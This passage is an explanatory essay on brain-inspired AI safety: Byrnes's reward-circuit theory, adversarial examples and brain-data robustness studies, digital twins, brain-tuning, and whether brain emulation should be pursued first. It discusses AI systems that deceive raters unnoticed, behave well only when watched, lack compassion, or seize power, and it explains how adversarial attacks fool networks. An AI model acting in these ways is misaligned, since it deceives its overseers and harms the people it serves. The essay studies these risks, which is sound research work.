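Byrnes has developed his own account of where human goals come from. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk magazine by an AI researcher who finds the account promising, describes it in detail. Byrnes divides the brain into a "learning subsystem" and a "steering subsystem". The learning subsystem is mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. He estimates that it makes up about 96% of the human brain by volume, and it can do very little at birth. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and is mostly innate.

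They work together roughly as follows:

1. The learning subsystem builds a model of the world from experience and uses it to produce thoughts and plans.
2. The steering subsystem has simple senses of its own. One of its parts, the superior colliculus, detects movement, faces and threats before a baby has learned what a face is.
3. When innate circuits detect something important, they cause a reaction such as fear or laughter, and send out signals that train the learning subsystem.
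4. Circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors learn to predict these reactions from what is going on in the learning subsystem.
5. The predictions go back to the steering subsystem, so that a thought alone can set off a reaction or a reward. This affects which plans a person pursues and what they learn next.

The fourth step explains how a learned concept can set off an evolutionarily ancient feeling. Suppose a young scientist makes a mistake in front of someone whose work she admires, and feels ashamed. She had to learn the concept of a famous scientist. Her genes can't have built it into her steering subsystem, and they couldn't specify in advance which of her neurons would come to represent it. How the concept comes to trigger shame is what cognitive scientists call a symbol grounding problem, the problem of connecting abstract symbols to what they stand for.

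A simple learning rule shows how a Thought Assessor could make the connection, though real ones would be more complicated. Let z_i be the activity of neuron i in the learning subsystem, and s_k the strength of innate reaction k. The assessor for that reaction predicts

p_k = Σ_i w_ki z_i

and then adjusts each weight in proportion to its error:

Δw_ki = η (s_k − p_k) z_i

where η sets the speed of learning. If neuron i is active when the reaction is stronger than predicted, its weight rises. If the neuron is no help in predicting the reaction, its weight ends up near zero. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors.

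Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. He thinks circuits in the hypothalamus cause it when there are mild signs of danger but no serious threat, as when someone tickles a baby. An assessor learns which patterns of the baby's brain activity predict this combination. As the child's model of the world grows, the assessor can respond to peekaboo and eventually to jokes, which no innate circuit could recognise. Researchers have found circuits for laughter in tickled rats.

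Other findings fit the theory. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if many specific instructions had evolved in those regions while the cortex relied on learning. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase socialising afterwards. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches a song the bird remembers from its tutor, so an innate drive can evidently use something the bird has learned. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre.

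This evidence supports the general division better than it supports Thought Assessors, which nobody has confirmed in detail. The Asterisk writer thinks that testing the theory properly would take large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years.

### Competence without compassion

Suppose Byrnes is right, and engineers copy the learning subsystem but write their own rewards. They then have to choose every s_k. If they include nothing like the discomfort most people feel when someone else is in pain, no assessor will learn to predict it. The AI will still learn a great deal about pain, because understanding people is useful for almost any plan that involves them, so it could know exactly what would hurt someone and be indifferent to it.

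This makes Bostrom's second reason more precise. By Byrnes's estimate, engineers could copy 96% of the brain by volume and get no compassion. Safety depends on whether they copy the right few circuits, so a nearly complete copy may still be far from safe.

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes says that a good upbringing, which Yudkowsky's comment mentioned alongside emotions, would not be enough to make up for the missing circuits, even if a loving human family raised the AI. Upbringing matters, but instincts determine what a learner takes from it. A squirrel raised in the same house as a child would still want to bury nuts, even though the two have broadly similar learning machinery.

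Byrnes describes two ways to make brain-like AI safe, which may overlap. In the "controlled AGI" approach, designers decide what they want the AI to try to do and choose its rewards accordingly. In the "social-instinct AGI" approach, they give it something like the innate drives that lead people to care about each other. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes gives a reason to take the second approach seriously. Sufficiently human-like AIs can probably bring about a good future if humans can, and if humans can't, we are in trouble whatever we build.

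That argument gives us a reason to think that safe AI with human drives is possible, but not that any particular AI of this kind would be safe. People can bring about a good future or wreck it, so AIs with human drives could do either.

To make an AI kind by copying only part of the brain, engineers would need to know which circuits produce kindness, what triggers them and how they become attached to learned concepts such as "friend". They would also want to know which drives they could leave out. Byrnes has suggested turning off jealousy and strengthening sympathy. But social instincts didn't need to be simple to evolve. Byrnes can imagine one that helped our ancestors in 500 common situations, harmed them in 499 others and has no simple description.

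Much of Byrnes's work in 2025 concerned how human social rewards differ from the ones programmers usually write, which depend on what an AI visibly does or achieves. If people reward an AI for pleasing them, a deception that nobody notices earns as much as honest work. Human social rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking. For example, if somebody secretly offered a mathematician the proof of a famous conjecture and all the credit for it, she would enjoy the admiration, but she might refuse because she would know she hadn't earned it. Byrnes thinks an AI may need rewards that respond to its thoughts in this way.

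In late 2025 he described two such drives. One makes it pleasant to think that another person is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. The other makes it pleasant to think that people approve of you. Neither is reliably good. Someone can escape the discomfort of another person's suffering by not thinking about it or by deciding that the victim doesn't matter, and the desire for approval can become a desire for status. An AI with exact copies of both drives might find the same evasions and be better at them.

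Studying other animals might help separate the useful drives from the rest. An essay in Asterisk suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. It also mentions a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to learn from the maternal instinct, which lets a baby control a far more capable adult. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 27*, one reader recommends looking at elephants, because they are intelligent and don't hunt or make war. Another replies that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

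Byrnes says he has not solved the problem. *My AGI safety research* (2025), his review of that year, has separate headings for social instincts and for reward functions that wouldn't produce a ruthless AI. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* makes designing reward functions a priority alongside studying social instincts. After years of trying to understand human social drives, he spent four months working directly on how to apply them to AI. In his notes from that period, he still describes the code for good social motives as an unsolved problem.

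### Bostrom's ranking and today's language models

Bostrom compared neuromorphic AI with a mathematical ideal, AI that its designers might understand well, but companies have not built that kind. In his 2014 article, he also warned against "brute force", meaning the use of large amounts of computing power in place of insight, for example to run genetic algorithms. He objected to both brute force and neuromorphic AI because they could succeed before anyone fully understood the result. Today's language models are much closer to brute force than to his ideal.

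Bostrom's premise that neuromorphic AI would be messier than the alternative no longer holds in practice. Byrnes expects the cortex's learning algorithm to be simple enough for people to understand, but what it learns would be an enormous collection of unlabelled patterns. That description also fits language models. *Superintelligence 27* records Bostrom's point that designers can build AI to be understandable. That is still possible, and would still be safer, but such AI would have to compete with methods that already work.

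The premise that an incomplete copy may not inherit human values is stronger, and Byrnes's theory gives a plausible reason for it. But Bostrom's ranking leaves out a way for AI to acquire something like human values without a brain scan or explicit design. Language models learn much about human morality by imitating what people write, and companies then train them further to be helpful and honest.

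Nobody knows how deep a language model's imitation of human decency goes. The model might be better at describing decency than at acting on it, like the accountant whom Saver and Damasio studied. Still, imitating people is a better start than learning from rewards alone. A brain-like AI that learned everything from a programmer's rewards, without imitating anybody, could therefore be more dangerous than a language model, which gives Bostrom's ranking some new support.

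Engineers could let a brain-like AI read the same text, but the text might not have the same effect. Someone who reads a torturer's memoirs learns what torturers do without wanting to become one. If the AI used text only to learn about the world, reading about kindness would help it predict kind people's behavior without changing its own goals.

The training of language models also suggests an answer to Byrnes's question about what to put in the Judge. He assumed a simple program, but companies often use a second neural network trained on people's ratings of answers. It can recognise politeness or cruelty in cases that no programmer listed. When a reader suggested something similar, Byrnes agreed that the Judge could be a network but asked what examples to train it on. The ratings are also limited by the raters' judgement, and a capable AI may find answers that score well without being good.

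The difference between the two kinds of AI may be shrinking as companies rely more on reinforcement learning (RL), which trains AI with rewards. Byrnes addressed this in a July 2026 Q&A titled "RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI". Two weeks later, he published a post linking four ways of training language models to four kinds of misalignment.

Byrnes doesn't expect language models to reach general intelligence. He thinks researchers will end up with something closer to the brain's design, which learns continuously and plans using rewards. Language models have improved so quickly that this is far from certain, and Asterisk's writer accepts that if Byrnes is wrong, his model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. If he is right, engineers will need to find a substitute for human social instincts before they finish copying the part of the brain that learns.

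## Has borrowing from the brain made AI systems safer so far?

Borrowing from the brain has made some image-recognition networks harder to fool, but the best defence still uses no brain data. There is very little evidence about whether such borrowing makes AI more honest, kinder or easier to correct, the properties that matter most to the claims about emulation.

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault and colleagues evaluate a range of proposals for copying selected features of the brain. Three of them are the most relevant here:

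- Engineers could copy how the brain sees and hears, so that strange inputs confuse AI less often.
- They could adjust AI systems using recordings of people's brain activity, so that the systems represent the world more as people do.
- They could work out what the brain treats as rewarding, and give AI similar rewards.

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that many of the ideas they evaluate are at an early stage and exist mainly in white papers, blog posts and short talks. Researchers have tested the idea about the senses much more than the other two.

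### Why tiny changes fool a network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause an AI system to make a mistake. Mineault and colleagues describe a photograph of a chihuahua that a standard network confidently labels a microwave after changes too small for a person to notice.

A very simple network shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each pixel i by a weight w_i, adds up the results, and answers "microwave" if the total is high enough. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε will push every one in the direction that raises the total, which goes up by

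ε Σ_i |w_i|

A typical network of this kind takes in about 150,000 numbers per image, so changes too small to see can add up to a large shift. Real networks are more complicated, but attackers use the same idea. They follow the network's own calculations to find in which direction to change each pixel.

Part of the problem is that networks learn whatever distinguishes the pictures they train on. That could be the shape of a dog's ears, or a faint pattern that predicts the right answer just as well but is much easier to disturb. Animals had to recognise things in many conditions to survive, so evolution may have favoured brains that rely on features that are harder to disturb.

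Attackers could exploit these weaknesses in systems that people depend on. Researchers have found similar weaknesses in language models and in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human.

The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network while it learns and teach it the right answers to the attacks:

min_θ max_{|δ_i| ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y)

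Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change and L measures the network's error. The attacker looks for the δ that makes the error largest, and training adjusts θ to make that largest error as small as possible. This training takes a lot of computing power. According to Mineault and colleagues, the most robust networks on two standard sets of small images needed about as much as the language model GPT-3.5, and still did worse than people.

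### Training networks to see like mice and monkeys

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, tried to get robustness from mice instead:

1. They showed natural images to mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the visual parts of the cortex.
2. The recordings were very noisy, so they trained a model to predict the neurons' responses and used its predictions instead.
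3. They calculated how similar the predicted responses were for millions of pairs of images.
4. They trained a network to classify images, with a penalty whenever it treated a pair as more or less similar than the mouse's brain did.

In simplified form, the network minimises

L = L_task + λ Σ_{a,b} (S_net(a,b) − S_brain(a,b))²

where L_task is its error in classifying images, S is how similar the responses to images a and b are, and λ sets how much the mouse's brain matters. So the network doesn't copy any neuron. It learns which images a mouse's brain treats as alike.

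Mineault and colleagues collect the results of this experiment and three others that used data from macaque monkeys. In two of these, the data came from V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. In the third, it came from IT, a later area involved in recognising objects.

| Source of the brain data | Neurons | Test | Gain in accuracy over an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
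| Mouse V1 (2019) | About 8,000 | Random noise | 13 to 23 percentage points |
| Monkey V1 (2020) | 102 | Strong attacks | 18 to 37 points |
| Monkey V1 (2021) | 458 | Ordinary corruptions of the image | 9 points |
| Monkey IT (2022) | 188 | Weak attacks | 13 to 21 points on familiar kinds of image, 10 to 11 on new kinds |

These gains look large, but some of the tests were easy. Random noise is less dangerous than changes chosen by an attacker, although Li and colleagues also found some improvement against attacks. In one of the IT tests, the attacker could change each pixel by only about a quarter of the smallest brightness step an ordinary digital image can store. A standard benchmark for robust networks allows four steps, about 16 times as much.

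More importantly, the table compares these networks with ones that had no defence at all. Mineault and colleagues criticise most of the research for doing this, and say the useful comparison is with adversarial training. The 2020 experiment, which built an imitation of V1 into the front of existing networks, is a partial exception. The resulting networks reportedly beat the best existing methods by 3% on a mixture of attacks and ordinary corruptions.

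To make a fairer comparison, Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation in which a robust artificial network, the "teacher", stood in for the brain. They trained "student" networks on a simple task, then tested them on inputs altered to fool them. With the smallest amount of training data, a student that learned only from the teacher's answers got 45% of the altered inputs right. A student that also matched the teacher's internal responses got 62%, while one given adversarial training instead got 68%. Combining matching with adversarial training added at most another percentage point.

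Even a one-point gain could be useful, because engineers might otherwise need to double the computing power to get it. But the simulated teacher supplied perfect data, which real brains don't. In a second simulation with more realistic images, Mineault and colleagues added noise to the teacher's responses, and the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. They conclude that neural data offers a "rather narrow" direct path to more robust AI, though they hope that understanding the brain will inspire better methods.

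### How much of the benefit comes from the brain?

A penalty of this kind might help a network even if the brain data meant nothing, by stopping it from relying too much on details of its training images. Researchers can test this by shuffling the recordings so that they no longer match the images. According to *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021), shuffled data did not give Li's network similar benefits. In *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022), which used about 100 neurons from each anaesthetised monkey, shuffled data improved accuracy as much as real data did, but the real data made the network more resistant to attacks.

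So the recordings seem to contain something useful, but engineers may be able to get a similar benefit without them. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) used a penalty like Li's but calculated the similarities from the images' pixels instead of brain recordings, and this also made networks more robust.

There is also some doubt about how robust brains are. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, found a way to design adversarial images for neurons in a monkey's visual system. These neurons were about as easy to disturb as existing adversarially trained networks.

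A monkey might still tell a dog from a microwave, since other parts of its brain might correct the error. But the finding suggests one reason why people seem so hard to fool. Attackers usually design their images for an artificial network whose calculations they can follow, and nobody can follow the calculations in a living person's brain. Attackers could follow them in an emulation. Someone who stole a copy of the emulated nurse could search for images or sounds that mislead her, test millions of them, and use the best ones on every other copy. Even a perfect copy might therefore be easier to fool than the original woman.

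More recent studies have kept finding benefits from brain data. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and found the gains its title describes. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) aligned networks with seven successive areas of the human visual system. Networks aligned with the later areas resisted attacks better than those aligned with V1, so the choice of brain area to copy may matter a good deal.

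But making a network robust doesn't necessarily make it more like a brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with two higher visual areas in macaques, V4 and IT, and found little similarity. Earlier work had found that robust networks were better than others at predicting activity in V1, so the result may depend on the brain area and on how researchers measure similarity. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes the related point that a network can be hard to fool and still not sort things into categories as people do. A robot that relies on such a network might misunderstand an instruction to clear away the rubbish, because it might not class the same things as rubbish as people do.

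### Why a digital twin is not an emulation

Li's team used a model of the mouse's brain to clean up their recordings. Neuroscientists now call such models digital twins. A sensory digital twin is an artificial network trained to predict how neurons respond to what an animal sees or hears.

Most twins of the visual system have two parts. A "core", which all the neurons share, turns an image i into a list of features c_1(i), c_2(i) and so on. A "readout" for each neuron n then combines these features to predict its response:

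s_n = Σ_k u_nk c_k(i)

The weights u_nk are different for each neuron, and the model learns them, along with the core, from recordings.

Stanford Medicine (2025) announced a digital twin of the mouse's visual cortex that could predict responses to kinds of images it had not been trained on and infer some of the neurons' anatomical features. The senior author, Andreas Tolias, who also worked on the 2019 mouse experiment and the roadmap, wants researchers to try large numbers of experiments on the twin and then repeat the most promising ones in a real brain.

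Mineault and colleagues estimate how much recording a good twin would take. They combine results from ten studies and find that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = σ(a log t + c)

Here t is the recording time, a and c are numbers fitted to each brain area, and σ is a function that rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off just below 1. Accuracy is the share of a neuron's responses that the model explains, excluding random variation that no model could predict. They estimate that reaching 80% accuracy would take about 3 hours of recording in a monkey's V1, 8 hours in a mouse's V1 and 26 hours in a monkey's V4. A single session with modern electrodes lasts at most 3 or 4 hours.

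Pooling data from several animals reduces the amount of recording needed from a new one. Researchers trained one core on recordings of about 66,000 neurons from eight mice. It then needed only 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse to do as well as a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone.

This makes digital twins of an animal's visual areas look achievable. But the estimates mostly cover responses to photographs similar to those in the training data, and the 80% target is only for predicting neurons' responses. Nobody knows how much data would be enough to make AI safe, or which neurons it should come from.

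Even a perfect sensory twin would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because it would match the brain's outputs without reproducing their causes. In the model above, each neuron's response depends on the image and the shared core but not on any other neuron, so deleting half the neurons would not affect the rest. In a brain, or a faithful emulation of one, the same loss could change how the remaining neurons respond. The twin also has no memories or wishes, so it cannot be kind.

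Mineault and colleagues use the term "embodied digital twin" for a more ambitious model that would include the animal's movements, body and surroundings. It could act in a virtual world and would be more useful for studying safety. But it would still learn mainly from recorded activity and behaviour, so people would have less reason to trust it in situations unlike those recorded.

### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

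A new project at Stanford University aims to build a digital twin of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. The main donors are the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary. Stanford has not said how much money the project will receive.

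In the *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, 2026), participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, remember them and describe them. Powerful MRI scanners will locate their brain activity to within about a millimetre, and magnetic sensors worn on the head will time it to within about a millisecond. The researchers will train a model on both kinds of data and test it on tasks and datasets not used in training.

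They hope that combining the two measurements will reveal more than either contains, and produce a model as detailed as one made from recordings by electrodes inside the brain. They call this a hypothesis, which seems right. Mineault and colleagues warn that each point in an ordinary MRI scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons, and that many different models can explain the same scan equally well. If two groups of neurons within the same cubic millimetre swapped functions, the scan might look exactly the same. The extra timing data will rule out some of these possibilities, but probably not nearly enough to identify what individual neurons do.

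The Transmitter reports that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and scientifically useful. Its name is also open to dispute. Ruohan Zhang says in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* that a true twin represents a specific individual and stays connected to that person's brain through data. By that definition, a model that learns what 100 brains have in common would not be a digital twin.

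TRIBE v2, a similar model from Meta, suggests that such models may be good at predicting a group's average brain activity. The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* reports that, on the best data, the model's predictions have a correlation of about 0.4 with that average, which corresponds to about 16% of the variation, although some of the rest is noise. For people it has never seen, the model also predicts the group's average activity better than most of those people's own scans do. This is impressive and useful for neuroscience, but giving an AI a particular person's conscience would require knowing how that person differs from the average.

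The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that other teams are spending tens of millions of dollars in the hope that brain models, like language models, will keep improving with more data. It also describes a debate between Mineault and Brunton about whether models that predict brain activity will help to explain it. Brunton's team had made a virtual fly walk using a model of a worm's brain. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, is sceptical that such models can explain the brain, saying in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), "You can't explain one black box with another black box."

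Pavlick's objection is a little too strong, because researchers can experiment much more freely on an artificial network than on a brain. But it is a reason to doubt that better predictions alone will make AI safer. The Stanford team, whose stated aims are to advance neuroscience and improve the treatment of brain disorders, doesn't promise that they will.

### Tuning language models on brain activity

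A digital twin learns to predict brain activity from scratch. Researchers can also adjust an existing language model to match brain activity, which they call brain-tuning. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes aligning a model's internal representations with recordings of people's brains during a natural task, such as listening to a story.

The safety argument for training AI on brain recordings is that ordinary training mostly rewards a model for its answers, and a model can reach the right answer in the wrong way. If the recordings contain traces of how people think, developers could use them to reward the model for reaching an answer as a person would. Mineault and colleagues hope this would help AI learn from fewer examples and cope better with new situations.

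In 2025, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva tested brain-tuning on three families of speech models, using brain scans of people listening to stories. The tuned models better matched new brain recordings in regions that process meaning, and did better on a range of language tasks. In a second 2025 study, Moussa and Toneva tuned models on several people at once. This increased the models' similarity to brain activity by up to 50%, and they needed only a fifth as much data to predict a new person's brain activity.

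These are real improvements in similarity and competence, but the studies weren't designed to measure whether the models lied less, refused dangerous requests more often or behaved well when nothing suggested they were being watched. In her 2026 essay, Toneva recommends using such models to study the brain, much as biologists use mice.

A 2024 study by Karpov and colleagues came closer to testing values. They trained several small language models on people's moral judgements, on brain scans of people making moral judgements, or on both. The training did not significantly increase the models' resemblance to the brain scans. Even a closer resemblance would have been weak evidence of good character, as the case of Saver and Damasio's accountant suggests.

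The recordings also probably reveal little about what people would do. When somebody lies in a scanner listening to a story, their brain activity may show how they understand the word "betray", but they are not deciding whether to betray a friend. The Asimov Press essay on brain emulation describes how its author began his research hoping that transferring thought and behaviour from brains into AI would bring AI closer to our values. He is now less certain, given how fast AI is developing.

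### Finding out what the brain rewards

Mineault and colleagues also suggest inferring the brain's own reward functions, the signals that teach it what to pursue and avoid. This is close to Byrnes's search for the drives behind human kindness. They list three ways to do it:

- Researchers could train artificial networks on different goals and see which one develops activity most like the brain's.
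- They could use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from what someone does to what they must be trying to achieve.
- They could compare related species to find out how their drives evolved.

Working backwards from behaviour is difficult because many different rewards can explain the same actions. If the nurse stays late to sit with a dying patient, she may want to comfort him, to be admired by her colleagues, or to avoid feeling guilty about leaving. An AI that learned to want admiration would look as kind in the data as one that learned to want patients comforted, but it would leave the patient once nobody else was there to see.

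Brain recordings might help distinguish motives that produce the same behaviour. If the circuits that respond to other people's approval show little activity while the nurse sits with her patient, she is less likely to be doing it for admiration. But researchers would first have to know which circuits those are. This is still a research programme, and no one has yet built an AI with a reward function copied from a human brain that could be tested.

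### An upload without the scan

*Alignment as Uploading with More Steps*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes training an AI to imitate a particular person closely enough to do the job of an upload, which nobody can make yet. The post argues that if a person ran a faster copy of themselves, the copy would be more capable than they are but would probably still be on their side. A powerful mind can therefore share the goals of a weaker one, at least in principle.

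Training an AI to imitate a person has big practical advantages. Nobody has to slice up a brain, engineers already know how to do this kind of training, and they can start with someone they have good reason to trust.

But it has the same weakness as the language model trained on a diary, which can only guess at memories that its owner never wrote down. Small errors can also build up. Suppose the imitator makes a mistake on a fraction ε of its steps in a task that takes T steps. If each mistake affects only one step, about εT steps go wrong. But a mistake may put the imitator in a situation that the person never faced, where it has no example to follow. If every later step then goes wrong too, the expected number of bad steps is roughly

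εT × T/2

At an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 5 bad steps in a 100-step task, instead of 0.1, and over 100 in a 500-step task.

The person can reduce this problem by correcting the imitator whenever it gets into trouble, which gives it examples of how to recover. This works as long as the person can keep up with the imitator and recognise its mistakes. It would stop working once the imitator became much faster or more capable than the person, which is when they would most need it to share their values.

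Recordings of brain activity might help by giving the imitator some information about why the person acted as they did, but current recordings are much too crude to make an imitator anything like an upload.

### Which safety properties have researchers tested?

In tests, brain data has modestly improved networks' ability to recognise images that someone has altered or that noise or blur has spoiled. Researchers have also tested whether it makes language models better at some language tasks. AI safety has also gained something from neuroscientists' methods, which Mineault and colleagues credit with inspiring some of the techniques for looking inside artificial networks. But using these methods to inspect an AI doesn't require the AI to resemble a brain.

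The experiments on vision and brain-tuning did not test whether borrowing from the brain makes an AI honest, willing to accept correction, or unlikely to seize power if it gets the chance, or whether good behaviour lasts as the system keeps learning. A first test on brain-tuned language models would be cheap. Researchers could tune one copy of a model on real brain recordings and another on shuffled ones, then give both the tests for deception that AI companies already use. If the two copies lied equally often, the real recordings would not have made the model more honest, even though they had made it more like a brain.

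## Should emulation be pursued before other kinds of AI?

Pursuing emulation first was reasonable when nobody could tell which kind of general AI would arrive soonest. It is much harder to defend now, because emulating a human is probably decades away and AI built from scratch may reach human level much sooner. A long international pause on AI development could make emulation worth pursuing again, but the research would still tend to give AI developers some of the brain's methods before it produced an emulated person anyone could trust.

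### Buying time to think

The case for pursuing emulation first is largely that it could provide more time to think. In Salamon and Shulman's example, a project with a four-year lead gains 4,000 years of thinking time because its emulations run at 1,000 times human speed.

This calculation holds only if the fast emulations are already at work when the lead begins. If the project needed three of its four years to get from a first emulation to fast and well-tested ones, it would have 1,000 years of thinking time left. An emulated scientist who trains an AI system as an experiment would also have to wait for the same computers as everyone else. At 1,000 times human speed, a week of training would feel to her like about 19 years. So the extra time would help most with problems that people can solve by thinking, such as proving that a design is safe, and least with problems that need many large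 experiments.

### Two transitions or one

Emulations would probably not remain the most powerful minds for long. Bostrom argues that de novo AI can eventually become more capable than any emulation, because the brain's architecture limits how far an emulation can improve. People who had safely introduced emulations would still have to survive the arrival of more powerful de novo AI, which he calls the second transition. On this argument, if de novo AI came first, there would be only one dangerous transition, because emulations that arrived later would be the weaker kind of mind.

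Eth accepts that there would be two transitions but thinks the total risk would be lower. He expects the first, to emulations, to be fairly safe because none of the seven billion human-level minds alive when he wrote in 2017 had taken over the world. Brains also tolerate small faults, so a slightly imperfect emulation might still be safe, and he sees no reason to expect the same of de novo AI. An emulation could try to make itself smarter, but it would probably improve slowly because the brain is so messy.

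Eth therefore thinks emulation matters mainly for how it would affect the second transition, and he gives several reasons to expect a good effect. People could choose intelligent and ethical researchers to upload, and the emulations would then work on de novo AI at high speed. Some proposals for making AI safe have it learn values by watching people and receiving their feedback, and fast emulations could supply much more feedback in the same time. Eth also draws on Hanson's forecast that most emulations would be more patient than people today, make fewer mistakes, coordinate better and prepare more for disasters. Such a population might find it easier to agree not to build an unsafe AI.

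Eth acknowledges that Hanson's forecast also gives reasons for worry. Companies in its very competitive economy might treat safety measures as a luxury, and would choose whom to copy based on profit rather than ethics. Even before such a market existed, the first people uploaded would be those willing to undergo a destructive, poorly tested procedure, and someone that comfortable with risk may be the wrong person to put in charge of the second transition.

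The first transition could also produce very powerful minds sooner than Eth expects. Emulations could increase intelligence without understanding it by making random changes to thousands of copies, keeping the few that scored best on difficult problems, and repeating the process. Most of the copies would be damaged, so probably only people who didn't mind creating and deleting damaged minds would try this. The surviving copies wouldn't have been tested for kindness. Eth may be right that the process would be slow, but we don't know how much a brain can improve before its values change.

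He also argues that if a team of fast, intelligent and well-chosen emulations couldn't build a safe de novo AI, biological people would be even less likely to. This is persuasive for a world where emulations already exist, but it leaves out what researchers would have to invent to create them.

### What the research would produce on the way

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true human emulation would be very valuable. She could increase her own intelligence and might then find a way to prevent a catastrophe from other AI. The essay's objection is to nearly everything that would happen before she existed:

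1. A human emulation needs many separate advances, in modelling neurons, wiring, chemistry and learning, and some are far harder than others.
2. Researchers will therefore have some of these parts working long before they have them all.
3. Some of the parts will contain what makes human brains so powerful.
4. AI developers can use such a part without making the result human, because they only need it to work.
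5. So they will probably use it to build more capable AI, without human values, before anyone finishes an emulation.

The essay uses "partial brain emulation" broadly enough to include a very accurate model of how a single neuron changes over a long time, and sometimes even the tools for making such a model. On this view, solving 5% or even 95% of the problems of emulation is harmful, and only solving almost all of them is good.

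Emulation research could be risky even if researchers start with flies and mice. An emulated mouse can't take over the world, but somebody else could take its cortex, make it many times larger and train it with the methods that AI companies already use. Whether this would produce a powerful AI is uncertain, but we could infer little about the result's safety from the safety of the original mouse.

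The recordings and scans would also be useful to AI developers. Researchers would spend decades collecting expensive data as they worked up from insects to mice, monkeys and people. Someone would very likely try training neural networks on that data before a human emulation was complete.

The third step in the argument is the least certain, since neuroscience seems to have contributed little to AI recently. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo by the user djbinder on the forum LessWrong, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Djbinder wrote the memo with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and says that Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain this estimate and most of the detailed calculations. The calculations help identify which assumptions matter, but their precise figures deserve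 little trust.

The two arguments can be reconciled. Djbinder extrapolates from how much neuroscience has helped AI so far, and according to the essay, neuroscience hasn't got far enough to help. A small programme that achieves little would then do little harm. The danger would grow as a programme started to succeed, which is uncomfortable for supporters of emulation, and one that came close to emulating a person could do a great deal of harm.

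### Filling the gaps by training

Emulation researchers might try to shorten this dangerous period by using machine learning to fill in whatever they couldn't measure. For example, if nobody knew how sleep changes synapses, engineers could train that part of the model until the emulation remembered the previous day's events. The emulation would then work, but possibly not in the same way as the person's brain.

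The essay argues that each gap filled this way weakens the reason to trust the result. Finding a learning rule that makes a model capable is much easier than finding the one people have. An emulation with a substitute rule might behave like the original for thirty seconds and then become less human as it learned more. AI developers would also have seen how to combine part of a brain with machine learning, which the essay argues should be prevented.

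A project would struggle to keep everything secret until it had emulated a complete person, because it would need many specialists for many years, and some of them would leave. Even if the project copied the brain without learning any of its methods, it could also copy a small piece of cortex, and so could others with the same tools. The essay therefore argues that researchers probably can't go straight from having nothing dangerous to having a trustworthy emulation.

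### Does this rule out brain mapping?

Byrnes agrees that a project aiming at true human emulation would create dangerous AI capabilities before it succeeded. But in his 2023 post *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, he is enthusiastic about some kinds of connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. His reply to the essay depends on his distinction between the parts of the brain that learn and the parts that supply innate drives.

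He thinks the dangerous secret is how the cortex learns, and that a map of a whole brain would add little to what is already available on that subject. Neuroscientists have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and anyone can access the cubic millimetre of it that they have densely reconstructed. A connectome is also a snapshot, so it might help someone work out what an animal knew when it died, but it reveals much less about how the animal figured out something new. AI companies have less need of a snapshot because their language models are already very good at using existing knowledge.

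Byrnes describes the circuits behind innate drives as a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own particular job, such as keeping track of loneliness. Researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so finishing would take centuries at that rate. A connectome would show how the groups connect and help researchers choose the most important ones to study. If some of these groups produce compassion, engineers might learn how to give an AI something similar. Byrnes hopes that work on the methods now could lead to a basic human connectome by about 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short.

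The essay's author concedes that connectomics might be beneficial but doubts that anyone can tell in advance. Researchers have often said that they would speed up dangerous AI a little to make it much safer, and funders who believed them paid for work that turned out to be harmful. Byrnes replies that a bad record is a reason to examine such arguments closely, not to reject them all, since otherwise nobody could publish any research on making AI safe.

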